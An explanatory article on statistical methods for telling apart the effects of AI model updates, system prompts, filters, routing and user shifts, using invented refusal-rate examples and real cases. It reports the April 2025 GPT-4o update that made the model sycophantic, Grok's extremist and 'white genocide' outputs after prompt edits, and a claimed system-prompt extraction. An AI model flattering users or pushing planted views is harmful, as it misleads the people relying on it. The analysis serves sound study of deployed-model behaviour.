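He and colleagues argue that the lowest estimate is probably too low, because it attributes a steep rise in early 2026 to the calendar rather than to AI. It is hard to be sure they are right. Growing effects usually make a two-way estimate too small, as in the invented rollout, but here the two-way estimates were larger. By early 2026, most developers were using AI, and the output of the few who weren't had risen too.

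The study also tested whether AI users gained more than non-users after three new Claude models came out. The estimated extra gains were 0.16 log points (about 17%) after Sonnet 4.5, −0.01 after Opus 4.5 and −0.25 after Opus 4.6, none of them statistically significant. A placebo test with a made-up release in August 2025 gave an estimate of 0.09 log points. After Opus 4.6, only 36 developers had at least one month without recorded AI use.

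The comparison group was also contaminated. Of the 113 developers with no logged AI use, 36 had at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-made. Automated reviewers checked most pull requests, including those of people who wrote their own code, so a better model could have affected the work of "non-users" too.

Sometimes a provider updates everyone at once, which leaves no comparison group. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (2026) describes a design platform that changed its models during an experiment on something else. The server error rate in the experiment's control group fell from 1.303% to 0.328%. The researchers did not attribute the drop to the upgrade, because traffic and the season had also changed.

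*Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) proposes comparing users of the same version who do different kinds of work, since a new model may be much better at coding but only slightly better at writing. On simulated data, the method recovered 81% to 88% of the true effect, compared with 63% for a method that did not account for versions. With real users, the method would need coders and writers to respond the same way to everything else, including the marketing that accompanies a release.

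### What a test of earlier trends can miss

Analysts commonly defend the parallel trends assumption by showing that the groups followed similar trends before the update. They replace the single d in the equation with a separate coefficient for each period before and after the update, measured relative to the last period before it. If the pre-update coefficients are close to zero, the groups were not visibly diverging before the update.

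Jonathan Roth showed in 2022 that such tests often miss divergences large enough to matter. Suppose the gap between the invented assistant's updated users and its pinned customers had been widening by 0.01 points a day for reasons unrelated to the update. Over 30 days, this would bias the estimate by 0.3 points. With 30 earlier days of independent requests, a test at the 5% level would detect the trend only about 20% of the time. At 0.02 points a day, the bias would be 0.6 points, a third of the estimate, and the test would miss the trend about 40% of the time.

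Roth also found that keeping only the analyses that pass the test can make the bias worse. When a real divergence passes, random variation in the last days before the update has often hidden it. The effect estimate uses those same days as its baseline, so the variation distorts the estimate too.

Yeverechyahu, Mayya and Oestreicher-Singer (2024) relied on such a test in *The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-Source Innovation*, a study of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, which supported Python but not R when it launched in October 2021. The researchers concluded that parallel trends held because the differences between Python and R projects before the launch were not statistically significant. Their graph used 99% intervals, which are wider than the usual 95% intervals and make the test easier to pass.

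A failed test can also be ambiguous. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) compares ordinary Reddit forums with adult ones and dates the treatment to August 2024. The gap between them was already rising before then, after Google launched AI Overviews, its AI-written search answers, in the United States in May. The study interprets this as early exposure to the treatment, which is plausible, but groups drifting apart for other reasons would produce the same pattern.

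In 2023, Ashesh Rambachan and Roth proposed asking how far the assumption could be wrong before the conclusion changed, instead of passing or failing it. One version of their method assumes that any divergence after the update is at most M times the largest divergence between neighbouring periods before it. Suppose the gap between the invented assistant's two groups had changed by 0.3 points between the two months before the update.

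| M | Possible effect of the update, before sampling error |
|---|---|
| 0 (parallel trends hold exactly) | 1.8 points |
| 1 | 1.5 to 2.1 points |
| 2 | 1.2 to 2.4 points |
| 6 | 0 to 3.6 points |

The conclusion that the update raised refusals therefore holds unless the groups diverged at least six times as much after the update as before. Another version of the method extends the earlier divergence as a straight line and limits how much its slope can change.

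The same reasoning makes the Fable 5 result less certain. Hua's placebo test compared the weeks before the model's release with the suspension. Developers had no access to Fable 5 in either period, so the estimate should have been close to zero. It was −2.6 points, with an interval from −6.2 to +1.1. This could reflect chance or a real divergence between the groups. If the groups could diverge by 2.6 points in either direction, the effect of access to Fable 5 could be anywhere from −1.2 to +4.0 points before accounting for sampling error.

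### One updated group

A provider can have millions of requests but only one updated group. If the requests in the invented example are independent, the margin of error on the 1.8-point estimate is about 0.24 points. That margin covers chance differences between requests, but not a shock to a whole group, such as a large pinned customer launching a new product. More requests would not reduce the uncertainty from such shocks.

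In 2011, Timothy Conley and Christopher Taber showed how to use the variation among comparison groups to estimate how much a group's average moves without the change, if there are enough groups. A simplified version of their method ranks the groups by how much their averages rose. Suppose the pinned customers are 19 separate companies. If the updated users' refusal rate rose by 3.0 points, more than at any of the 19, their rise ranks first of 20, which gives a p-value of 1/20, or 5%. If refusals rose by more than 3.0 points at three of the companies, the p-value is 4/20, or 20%, and the updated users' rise is no longer unusual. The ranking assumes that all groups are equally variable. Small customers' rates usually vary more than those of a large user base, which can make a real effect look ordinary.

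The Stack Overflow study has this problem. It compared one affected site with four others, so even the largest fall of the five would have a p-value of 20% by this method. The published p-value was below 1%. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues calculated their standard errors in a way that allows for shocks within a month, but not for a lasting change that affected only Stack Overflow. The large and growing decline makes ChatGPT a likely cause, but the published p-value overstates the strength of the evidence.

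### Combining several comparison groups

Sometimes no single group resembles the updated users, but a mixture of groups does. Alberto Abadie and colleagues developed synthetic control for this situation in the 2000s. Each comparison group gets a weight of zero or more, and the weights add up to one. They are chosen so that the weighted average follows the updated group's course before the update as closely as possible. The average after the update, calculated with the same weights, is the counterfactual.

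Suppose the invented assistant had a second set of pinned customers, whose refusals rose from 6.0% to 6.9%. Giving the original pinned customers a weight of 2/3 and the new ones a weight of 1/3 reproduces the updated users' earlier rate:

Before: 2/3 × 3.0 + 1/3 × 6.0 = 4.0

After: 2/3 × 4.2 + 1/3 × 6.9 = 5.1

The estimated effect would be 7.0 − 5.1 = 1.9 points. A real analysis would match the groups on many earlier days rather than on one average. With a short history and many candidate groups, some weighted average will fit well by chance and then predict badly. Synthetic control also fails if the updated group's refusal rate before the update was higher than that of every comparison group, since no weighted average could match it.

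Synthetic difference-in-differences, which Dmitry Arkhangelsky and colleagues introduced in 2021, relaxes the parallel-trends requirement. It weights the comparison groups so that their average moves in parallel with the updated group before the update, then subtracts the constant gap that remains. It also gives more weight to the earlier periods that best predict the comparison groups' later level.

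In the Copilot study, Yeverechyahu and colleagues matched 1,187 Python projects with the same number of R projects. The ordinary two-way model estimated that Copilot added 6.8 commits (saved changes to the code) per project each quarter, an increase of about 40%. Synthetic difference-in-differences gave an estimate of 4.9, or 28%. The synthetic method's weights account for only part of the gap, because the ordinary model's estimate fell to 5.5 when the researchers limited it to the same projects.

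They then looked at an upgrade to Copilot's underlying model in June 2022. Compared with R projects, Python projects gained a further 1.8 commits per quarter that added no new functions and 0.3 that did. But Copilot was in a technical preview for its first three quarters, and access widened at about the same time as the upgrade, so some of the extra commits may have come from new users rather than a better model. The comparison with R projects cannot separate the two explanations, because R projects got neither the upgrade nor the wider access.

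## How can a new model be told apart from a new system prompt, filter or routing rule?

A comparison group cannot separate the effect of an update from that of a second change that reached only the same users. Suppose the invented assistant's updated users got new weights and a stricter filter on the same day, and the customers on the pinned snapshot got neither. The difference-in-differences estimate of 1.8 points then measures the combined effect of both changes.

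### Why more data can't separate simultaneous changes

To estimate separate effects, an analyst would give each change its own term in the regression:

Y_gt = a_g + l_t + w·W_gt + f·F_gt + e_gt

W_gt is 1 if group g has the new weights in period t and 0 otherwise. F_gt is the same indicator for the new filter, and w and f are the two effects. Because both changes reached the same users at the same moment, W_gt and F_gt are equal in every row of the data. Writing D_gt for both gives

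w·W_gt + f·F_gt = (w + f)·D_gt

The data therefore determine only the sum w + f, which is 1.8. Effects of 1.8 for the weights and 0 for the filter fit exactly as well as 0.9 and 0.9, or 2.5 and −0.7. Statisticians call the weight and filter indicators perfectly collinear. Ten more years of daily data would make the estimate of the sum more precise but would not help separate w from f.

Statistical software can hide this problem. Many regression programs drop one of two identical indicators and attribute the whole 1.8 points to the other, so an analyst might wrongly report that the filter had no effect. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, divides the total evenly between the two indicators regardless of their true effects.

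### Different dates and different groups

If the filter had arrived three days after the weights, the two indicators would differ only on those three days, so separating the weights' effect from the filter's would depend entirely on them. With 10,000 updated and 2,000 pinned requests a day, chance alone gives the daily gap between the groups a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. The margin of error on the weights' effect would then be about 0.6 points, and even years of data from before or after those three days would hardly reduce it. If the changes were ten days apart, the margin would be about 0.35 points.

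The analyst can also separate the changes if they reached different groups. Suppose app users got new weights and a new filter, API users got only the new weights, and pinned customers got neither. The effect of the weights is the change among API users minus the change among pinned customers, and any further change among app users is the effect of the filter.

This works only if the weights had the same effect on both channels. Suppose they added 0.9 points to refusals in the app but 0.4 through the API, and the filter added 0.9 in the app. The regression would give 0.4 points for the weights and 1.4 for the filter, 0.5 of which the weights caused. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2020), in *Two-way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences Estimators with Several Treatments*, prove that when effects vary between groups or periods, the coefficient for one change can include part of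 the effect of another. Leaving a change out of the regression can also bias the result, though sometimes by less than including it.

In November 2025, the web version of Grok's ratings jumped to 71.0. Comparing the web version with the API narrowed down the cause but did not identify it, because a new system prompt and a new routing rule would both have affected only the web version. Scarso and colleagues note that on November 7 Elon Musk, xAI's owner, reposted a claim that the company had updated the system prompts. New routing would fit the scores at least as well. Later that month, a different model, Grok 4 Fast, gave a rating of exactly 70 in all 20 API runs, while Grok 4 still averaged about 24. If xAI had started sending web users to Grok 4 Fast, the web ratings would have risen to about 70 without a new prompt.

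### A third difference

A filter often covers only one subject, so the analyst can also compare that subject with others. Suppose the invented assistant's new filter checks only health questions, which make up 20% of requests in both groups throughout.

| Change in refusal rate, in points (invented) | Health questions | Other questions | Health minus other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated users | +7.4 | +1.9 | 5.5 |
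| Customers on the pinned snapshot | +2.0 | +1.0 | 1.0 |
| Updated minus pinned | 5.4 | 0.9 | 4.5 |

The filter could not have affected other questions, so the 0.9 points in that column are due to the weights. The last figure, 4.5 points, is the triple-difference estimate of the filter's effect on health questions. Health questions are 20% of requests, so the filter's effect across all requests is 20% × 4.5 = 0.9 points. Subtracting the pinned customers' figures also removes the effect of events such as a disease outbreak that prompted riskier health questions in both groups.

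The method assumes that without the filter, the gap between health and other questions would have changed equally in both groups. This requires the new weights to have affected both kinds of question equally, which is doubtful if the provider trained the model to be more careful about medicine. If the weights added 2.9 points to refusals of health questions instead of 0.9, the filter added 2.5 points rather than 4.5.

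### Outcomes that only one change could affect

A negative-control outcome is one that a rival cause could have affected but the suspected cause could not. For example, a filter that only blocks requests can't change the wording of answers to the requests it lets through. If answers to cooking questions became 30% longer on the day of the update, something other than the filter must have changed. The analyst should compare similar requests, because blocking some of them can change the average length of the remaining answers.

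The wording of a refusal may also show whether a filter or the model produced it. A filter usually shows a fixed notice, whereas a model writes its own refusal, so an analyst can count the two separately. But the number of notices overstates the filter's effect, because the model would have refused some of the blocked requests anyway.

Logs that name the model behind each answer are more direct evidence. In early 2026, OpenAI's Codex answered some requests for GPT-5.3-Codex with the older GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* confirms that classifiers rerouted requests that showed signs of suspicious cybersecurity activity. OpenAI expected this to affect very little traffic and was still adding notices for users. In the forum thread *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a user who noticed slower and different answers on February 12 turned on logging and found that the logs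 named GPT-5.2.

OpenAI did not report how much the rerouting changed the quality of answers. Comparing the two models' answers in the logs would not measure this, because the classifiers selected requests that looked like security work. But OpenAI applied some checks to whole accounts, so a flagged developer could also get GPT-5.2 for ordinary code. Comparing answers to the same developer's ordinary requests before and after the flag would be fairer.

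### Replay with parts switched on and off

A provider that has kept the old weights and can turn the new filter off can replay the same requests through the old and new models, each with the filter on and off. Statisticians call this a factorial design. With it, the provider does not need to rely on differences in timing or exposure. The invented provider replays the 300,000 requests that updated users sent in the 30 days after the update.

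| Refusal rate on the same requests (invented) | Without the new filter | With the new filter | Effect of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 5.2% | 6.2% | +1.0 points |
| New weights | 6.1% | 7.0% | +0.9 points |
| Effect of the weights | +0.9 points | +0.8 points | |

Replaying the requests with the new weights and new filter should reproduce the 7.0% in the live logs. If it doesn't, the replay differs from the live system. The two changes together account for 7.0 − 5.2 = 1.8 points of the rise from 4.0%, and changes in the requests account for the other 1.2 points.

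The new weights raise refusals by 0.9 points if the provider adds them before the filter and by 0.8 points if it adds them after. The effect is smaller after the filter because the filter already blocks some requests that the model would refuse with the new weights. Adding both therefore raises refusals by 0.1 points less than the sum of their separate effects.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing gains among the players of a game, averages each part's effect over every order in which the parts could be added:

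Weights: (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85 points

Filter: (1.0 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.95 points

These shares always add up to the total, which makes them convenient for a report, but they are less useful for deciding what to undo. Removing only the filter would lower refusals by 0.9 points, and restoring the old weights while keeping the filter would lower them by 0.8. A change's share can differ much more from the effect of undoing it. If neither change had any effect alone but together they added 1.8 points, each would have a share of 0.9, although undoing either one would remove the whole rise.

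Using the same requests in every run makes small overlaps measurable. With four separate samples of 300,000 requests, the margin of error on the 0.1-point overlap would be about 0.17 points. With the same 300,000 requests in every run, it could be as small as 0.01 points if each version always treated a given request the same way and the changes overlapped on only 0.1% of requests. However, the number of runs doubles with each added part, so adding a new system prompt would require eight runs, and testing ten parts would require 1,024.

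### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Replay can separate parts that a provider can switch on and off, but not changes trained together into a single set of weights. For example, OpenAI expected its later-withdrawn update to GPT-4o to be fairly subtle and did not announce it proactively. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, staff could see the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they edited the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday they began a full rollback that took about 24 hours.

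The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal (a score that training uses to make some kinds of answer more likely) based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, had said more briefly that the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

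Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thought the combination might have caused the problem. Testing changes one at a time can't reveal such an interaction. A factorial test could, but three training changes would require training eight versions of the model, which is far more expensive than switching a filter off.

Before the release, offline tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give a small group of users the new version and compare them with others, people seemed to like the update. varunprajan's *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience* quotes press reporting that people were also more likely to return daily to the version, known internally as HH. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more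 weight to the positive results and launched the update.

The A/B tests may well have measured the update's effect on approval correctly, but they tracked outcomes such as ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns without measuring flattery. People may enjoy flattery, so their approval can rise while the answers get worse.

Suppose an outside analyst had scored a sample of ChatGPT's answers for flattery every day. The analyst would have had data from these periods:

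| Date in 2025 | GPT-4o version | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Until April 23 | Old | Before the edit |
| April 24–25 | Mixed during the rollout | Before the edit |
| April 26–27 | New | Before the edit until late Sunday |
| April 28–29 | Mixed during the rollback | After the edit |
| From April 30 | Old | Reportedly still edited |

Only two full days of data come from the new version, both on a weekend. If flattery was much higher on those days than on earlier weekends and then fell after the rollback, the release would be the most likely cause, since few other causes would start and stop at the same times. But the series would not show which training change was responsible, because they were all released in the same weights. It would also be poor evidence on whether the prompt edit or the rollback reduced the flattery, because OpenAI began the rollback the day after the edit. Internal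 logs that recorded which version produced each answer could show whether the new version became less flattering immediately after Sunday night's edit.

The system prompt may also have contributed to the flattery. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt before and after the edit. The earlier prompt told GPT-4o to match the user's "vibe", and the later one told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". The comparison doesn't establish that the earlier line caused the flattery, especially as the line may already have been there before April 24. Replaying the same requests through the old and new weights under both prompts would show whether the prompt contributed.

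### Rerouted conversations in ChatGPT

OpenAI changed the routing in ChatGPT later that year. On September 2, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. By September 28, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had confirmed that testing had begun. Turley said the system could switch models for individual messages and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked (quoted in Willison, 2025).

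The router selects sensitive messages, so comparing rerouted answers with other answers would mix the effect of the model with that of the subject. If the router uses a numerical score with a fixed threshold, OpenAI could compare messages just above and below it (a regression discontinuity design), since users can hardly aim for a threshold they can't see. The result would apply only to messages near the threshold, not to messages from the most distressed users.

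On October 3, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress (OpenAI, *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). Around the same time, it expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives results both from live use and from offline tests of the previous and new GPT-5 models.

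| Subject | Fall in undesired responses in live use | Acceptable responses in offline tests | Fall in offline failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related conditions | 65% | 27% to 92% | 89% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77% to 91% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | About 80% | 50% to 97% | 94% |

The last column is calculated from the one before it. For self-harm, for example, failures fell from 23% to 9%, a reduction of 61%. The offline tests compare the models themselves. The live figure for self-harm covers both the new model and "additional safeguards", so it does not isolate the model's effect. OpenAI attributes the other two live reductions to the model update, but it measures them against the GPT-5 version of August 15, before the new routing began. If the live figures include rerouted messages, routing could account for part of those reductions.

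The live reduction for self-harm was four points larger than the offline one, but that difference can't be attributed to routing and other safeguards, because OpenAI chose offline prompts that were unusually likely to produce bad answers. Comparing live responses by date is more promising, because routing tests began at least five days before the model update. OpenAI could compare responses from those days with responses from before the tests and after the update, but it hasn't published figures for that period.

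### Grok's system prompts in 2025

Changes to Grok are easier to study because xAI began publishing its system prompts in 2025, after an employee's unauthorised edit in May led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Outside experts suspected the system prompt before xAI explained the incident. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that two computer scientists pointed to it as a way to change a chatbot's output very quickly. A fast change alone is weak evidence of a prompt edit, since a provider can also deploy new weights overnight. Grok's repeated mentions of one subject, whatever the question, were a better sign that someone had added an instruction.

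The New York Times later put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, repeating them with published system prompts that xAI had used on different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. With the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to say whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the July 6 prompt, which included an instruction to give "politically incorrect" answers, it said the left. By July 11, the prompt changes had moved more than half of the answers to the right and about a third to the left, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

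If the model behind the API stayed the same throughout the tests, the prompts caused these differences. This is good evidence that changing the prompt was enough to change Grok's politics. The tests do not show exactly what people saw on the social network X, where Grok also had other software around it and may have used different weights.

Measured effects also depend on the choice of baseline. The Times also tested a business version without xAI's public instructions, and its answers were much more neutral. *Don't Change My View* (2025) uses xAI's deployed Grok 4 prompt as its neutral baseline, although that prompt contains instructions such as "Trust your own knowledge and values". It therefore measures effects relative to xAI's own choices rather than to a model without instructions.

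In July 2025, xAI made several changes to Grok so close together that they would have been hard to separate in a daily series. PolitiFact reports that xAI changed the published prompt over the July 4 weekend, telling Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated code that prepared requests for the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Grok then praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI released a new model, Grok 4, on July 9, and edited its prompts again on July 11, 12 and 15.

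The Decoder attributes the extremist posts to the instruction to be politically incorrect, whereas xAI blamed the code update, which had brought back old instructions. Wccftech's *Grok meltdown xAI apologizes after 16 hour rampage echoing extremist posts* quotes the company's apology, which described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model" and said the update had been active for 16 hours. The times of the posts could help test xAI's explanation, because the edited prompt was in use for at least a day before the code update. If the extremist posts began only after 11 p.m. on July 7, the prompt alone was probably not enough to cause them, though it could still have made the old instructions more harmful. The recovery is less informative, because xAI removed the old code and also temporarily withdrew the instruction to be politically incorrect.

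A later edit would make a better natural experiment. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) documents that on July 12, xAI told the "Ask Grok" function on X to base its answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. According to Willison, the company added a similar line to Grok 4's prompt on July 15. Grok 4 could serve as a comparison group for "Ask Grok" during those three days if nothing else changed for either product.

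Even a replay with the right weights and prompt can give different results if the model searches the web. xAI found that when people asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched online and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme, so the answer depended on what others had recently posted. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) describes a study of nearly 500 American election races in which Grok recommended the Republican 92% of the time. When the researchers turned off web search, it refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases. They also found hidden instructions in some requests, which a tester who controls only the visible prompt can't hold constant.

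## How can a change in the model be told apart from a change in its users?

In the invented assistant's replay, changes in the requests accounted for 1.2 points of the 3.0-point rise in refusals. Analysts without the old system have to work from the logs, which also reflect changes in the users. New users arrive, existing users take on different tasks, and some leave or change their habits because of the update itself.

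### Splitting the rise into mix and rates

A town can have a high death rate because its residents are unhealthy or because they are old. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for separating the difference between two such rates into a part due to the mix of people and a part due to the rates within each group. The economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder independently developed regression versions for wage gaps in 1973. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) show in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* that the two approaches give identical results when the outcome is yes or no, the explanatory variables are categories, and the regression is linear. Kitagawa's version needs only each category's share and rate, so a provider could publish enough for the calculation without releasing any conversations.

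Suppose the invented assistant gets ordinary requests and security requests, which concern things like software vulnerabilities. Before the update, security requests made up 10% of the total, and the assistant refused 2% of ordinary requests and 22% of security requests. In the 30 days after the update, security requests made up 16% of the total, and the assistant refused 3% of ordinary requests and 28% of security requests.

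Before: 0.90 × 2 + 0.10 × 22 = 4.0%

After: 0.84 × 3 + 0.16 × 28 = 7.0%

Combining each mix with each pair of rates gives two more figures.

| Overall refusal rate (invented) | Old mix (90% ordinary, 10% security) | New mix (84% ordinary, 16% security) | Effect of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rates (2% and 22%) | 4.0% | 5.2% | +1.2 points |
| New rates (3% and 28%) | 5.5% | 7.0% | +1.5 points |
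| Effect of the rates | +1.5 points | +1.8 points | |

The change in rates added 1.8 points at the new mix of requests and 1.5 at the old one. The first figure is larger because the rate rose by six points for security requests but only one point for ordinary requests, and security requests make up more of the new mix.

Both figures are correct, but they apply to different sets of requests. If the change in rates is due to the update, 1.8 points is its effect on the requests people sent afterwards, which the replay and difference-in-differences also estimated, and 1.5 points is the effect it would have had on the previous month's requests. A developer whose customers still send the old mix should expect an effect of 1.5 points.

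Kitagawa avoided the choice by averaging:

Mix: (−0.06) × 2.5 + 0.06 × 25 = 1.35 points

Rates: 0.87 × 1 + 0.13 × 6 = 1.65 points

These add up to 3.0, but the 1.65 points are the effect on a mix halfway between those of the two months, which neither month had.

The choice of reference rates can reverse the conclusion. If the new version had refused 8% of ordinary requests and 3% of security requests, the extra security requests would have raised refusals by 1.2 points at the old rates and lowered them by 0.3 points at the new ones. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) looked for such reversals in the death rates of men and women in intensive care. Among patients with a moderately raised heart rate, differences in condition at admission seemed to raise men's death rate by 2.1 points with women as the reference group and to lower it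 by 0.7 points with men as the reference group, although the second figure was not statistically significant.

Linear regression produced at least one reversal in 27 of 139 patient subsets, and a pretrained transformer did so in 76. Most of the reversals were not statistically significant, but the results show that a more flexible model doesn't solve the problem. Quintero and colleagues recommend reporting both versions, which seems right for model updates too.

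### Reweighting, and what the categories hide

An analyst with individual records can get the same figures by reweighting. To give the later month the old mix, the analyst counts each ordinary request as 90/84, or 1.07, requests and each security request as 10/16, or 0.63. The later refusal rate is then 5.5%. Reweighting can account for many characteristics at once, such as language, country and subject, but rare kinds of request can get very large weights. If a kind of request grew from 0.1% to 5% of the total, giving the earlier month the new mix would mean counting each earlier request of that kind as 50, and a few conversations could determine the result.

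Some requests have no earlier counterpart, such as requests to edit images when the update introduced image editing. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) handles this by comparing the old and new rates only on a mix of cases that occurred in both periods. It attributes the differences in the rate that come from moving from the old mix to the shared one, and from the shared mix to the new one, to the change in mix.

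A harder problem is that requests can change within a category. Suppose the old version refused 10% of security requests about defending a system and 40% of those about attacking one. If 40% of security requests were about attacks, it would refuse 22% overall. If that share rose to 60%, the same version would refuse 28%. That would account for the whole increase in the invented example without any change to the model. Finer categories help, but each contains fewer requests and someone has to define them. Kitagawa called the part due to rates the "residual", a fitting name because it contains everything the categories miss.

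The labels must also depend only on the request. If a classifier reads the whole conversation, it may label a request as risky because the assistant refused it. A more cautious model would then seem to attract riskier users.

### Following the same people

Comparing each user with themselves removes differences between newcomers and existing users. If all the extra security requests came from newcomers, people who used the assistant in both months would have kept the old mix of requests. Their refusal rate would have risen from 4.0% to 5.5%, so the comparison would correctly estimate the effect at that mix as 1.5 points.

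But people also change as they gain experience. In its March 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with more recent users. The earlier group's conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, as judged by Claude. The gap was about 3 points when the comparison covered only similar tasks, and about 4 when it also accounted for the model, the country and the type of use.

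If people get better at using Claude with practice, some of that improvement will look like an effect of the update when the same users are compared before and after it. Anthropic's data can't establish how much people learn, because early adopters may have been more skilled from the start and, as Anthropic notes, the data leaves out people who signed up a year earlier and then stopped using Claude.

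Newer users who did not get the update could show how much improvement to expect from practice alone, provided they signed up at about the same time as those who got it.

### Difference-in-differences when the mix changes

In the earlier difference-in-differences example, the refusal rate among customers on the pinned snapshot rose from 3.0% to 4.2%. An unchanged snapshot would produce this rise if it refused 2% of ordinary requests and 22% of security requests throughout, while security requests grew from 5% to 11% of these customers' traffic. The security share of the updated users' traffic also rose by six points, so subtracting the pinned customers' rise removed the effect of the changing mix and gave the correct estimate of 1.8 points. If the pinned customers' mix had not changed, their refusal rate would have stayed at 3.0% and the estimate would have been 3.0 points.

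Economists have the same difficulty when a population is growing quickly. Sant'Anna and Xu (2023), in *Difference-in-Differences with Compositional Changes*, cite research on how the file-sharing service Napster affected music sales. Early internet users were younger and richer than later ones, many of whom were less willing to pay for recorded music. Average spending among internet users could therefore fall as more people came online, and an analyst who ignored this would overestimate how much Napster reduced music sales.

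Their method first compares like with like and then averages over the updated users' later mix. For the invented assistant, the calculation is as follows:

Ordinary requests: (3 − 2) − (2 − 2) = 1 point

Security requests: (28 − 22) − (22 − 22) = 6 points

Average: 0.84 × 1 + 0.16 × 6 = 1.8 points

This works even if the pinned customers' mix did not change. It still requires parallel trends within each kind of request, and both groups must have sent every kind of request in both periods.

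Many existing methods also adjust for the kind of request but assume that the mix is stable, so they average the effect over updated users' requests from both periods. With equal numbers of requests in the two months, 87% of these pooled requests are ordinary and 13% are security requests, and the estimate is 1.65 points. Sant'Anna and Xu prove that the bias is the average effect on the pooled requests minus the average effect on the later ones, here 1.65 − 1.8 = −0.15 points. If the update had raised refusals equally for both kinds of request, a change in the mix would have caused no bias.

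When the mix is stable, their method gives less precise estimates than the older methods, and the loss of precision grows with how much the effect varies between kinds of request. They therefore propose a test of whether the gap between the two estimates is larger than chance would produce. A small gap in noisy data is only weak reassurance, since a margin of error of half a point would easily hide a bias of 0.15.

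### Controlling for a consequence of the update

Analysts often add every available variable to a regression to make the comparison fairer, but this can make it less fair if the update affected one of those variables. Suppose the invented assistant's new version asks more clarifying questions, which makes conversations longer, and users in long conversations are more likely to ask for something it refuses. The table shows what both versions would do for the people who used the assistant in the later month.

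| Invented | Requests in long conversations | Refused in short conversations | Refused in long conversations | Refused overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 20% | 4.0% | 10.0% | 5.2% |
| New version | 35% | 4.9% | 10.9% | 7.0% |

The update raises refusals by 1.8 points. An analyst who controls for conversation length compares conversations of similar length and finds an effect of 0.9 points at each length. This comparison leaves out the other 0.9 points, which the update caused by making conversations longer.

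The analyst also can't safely interpret the remaining 0.9 points as the update's effect apart from its effect on length. After the update, the assistant may ask questions about all but the simplest requests, so only those conversations stay short. The analyst would then be comparing very simple requests on the new version with a broader range on the old one.

Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021) explain this in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* with a hypothetical civics class that aims to raise voter turnout. Students who still have little interest in politics after taking the class are probably the hardest to persuade. Students with little interest who never took it include many whom it would have persuaded. Comparing these two groups could make a useful class seem harmful, even if a lottery decided who took it. The bias can go in either direction and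 be of any size.

Even specialists often make this mistake. Montgomery and colleagues reviewed 75 experimental studies in three leading political science journals and found that 46.7% had controlled for a variable the treatment could have affected, or had used one to select cases. In 12% of the studies, the published analysis showed that the treatment had affected the variable.

Analysts can avoid the problem by controlling only for things recorded before the update, such as a user's plan or what they asked in the previous month. Whether to adjust for a change in the mix of requests depends on why it changed. If a news story brought in the additional security requests, removing their effect makes sense. If people sent more of them because the new version was better at security work, the change in mix is part of the experience effect, and an analyst who holds the mix constant estimates only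 the update's effect on the same requests.

### Users who leave

An update can also remove people from the data. Suppose so many security researchers stopped using the invented assistant that security requests fell from 16% to 6% of the total. Overall refusals would drop from 7.0% to 4.5%, even though the assistant refused each kind of request at the same rate as before. Restricting the analysis to people who used it in both months doesn't solve this, because it excludes the people the update drove away.

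An analyst who can't tell what would have happened to the missing people can still calculate the best and worst cases. The standard method, which the economist David Lee published in 2009, covers only people who would stay under either version. It assumes that the update doesn't cause some people to stay and others to leave. As *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) explains, this condition, called monotonicity, has to hold for every individual.

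Suppose a provider randomly gives 1,000 people the old version and 1,000 the new one, and a month later checks who is still active and who had a request refused in the last week.

| Invented experiment | Still active | Active users with a refusal | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 900 | 180 | 20% |
| New version | 810 | 162 | 20% |

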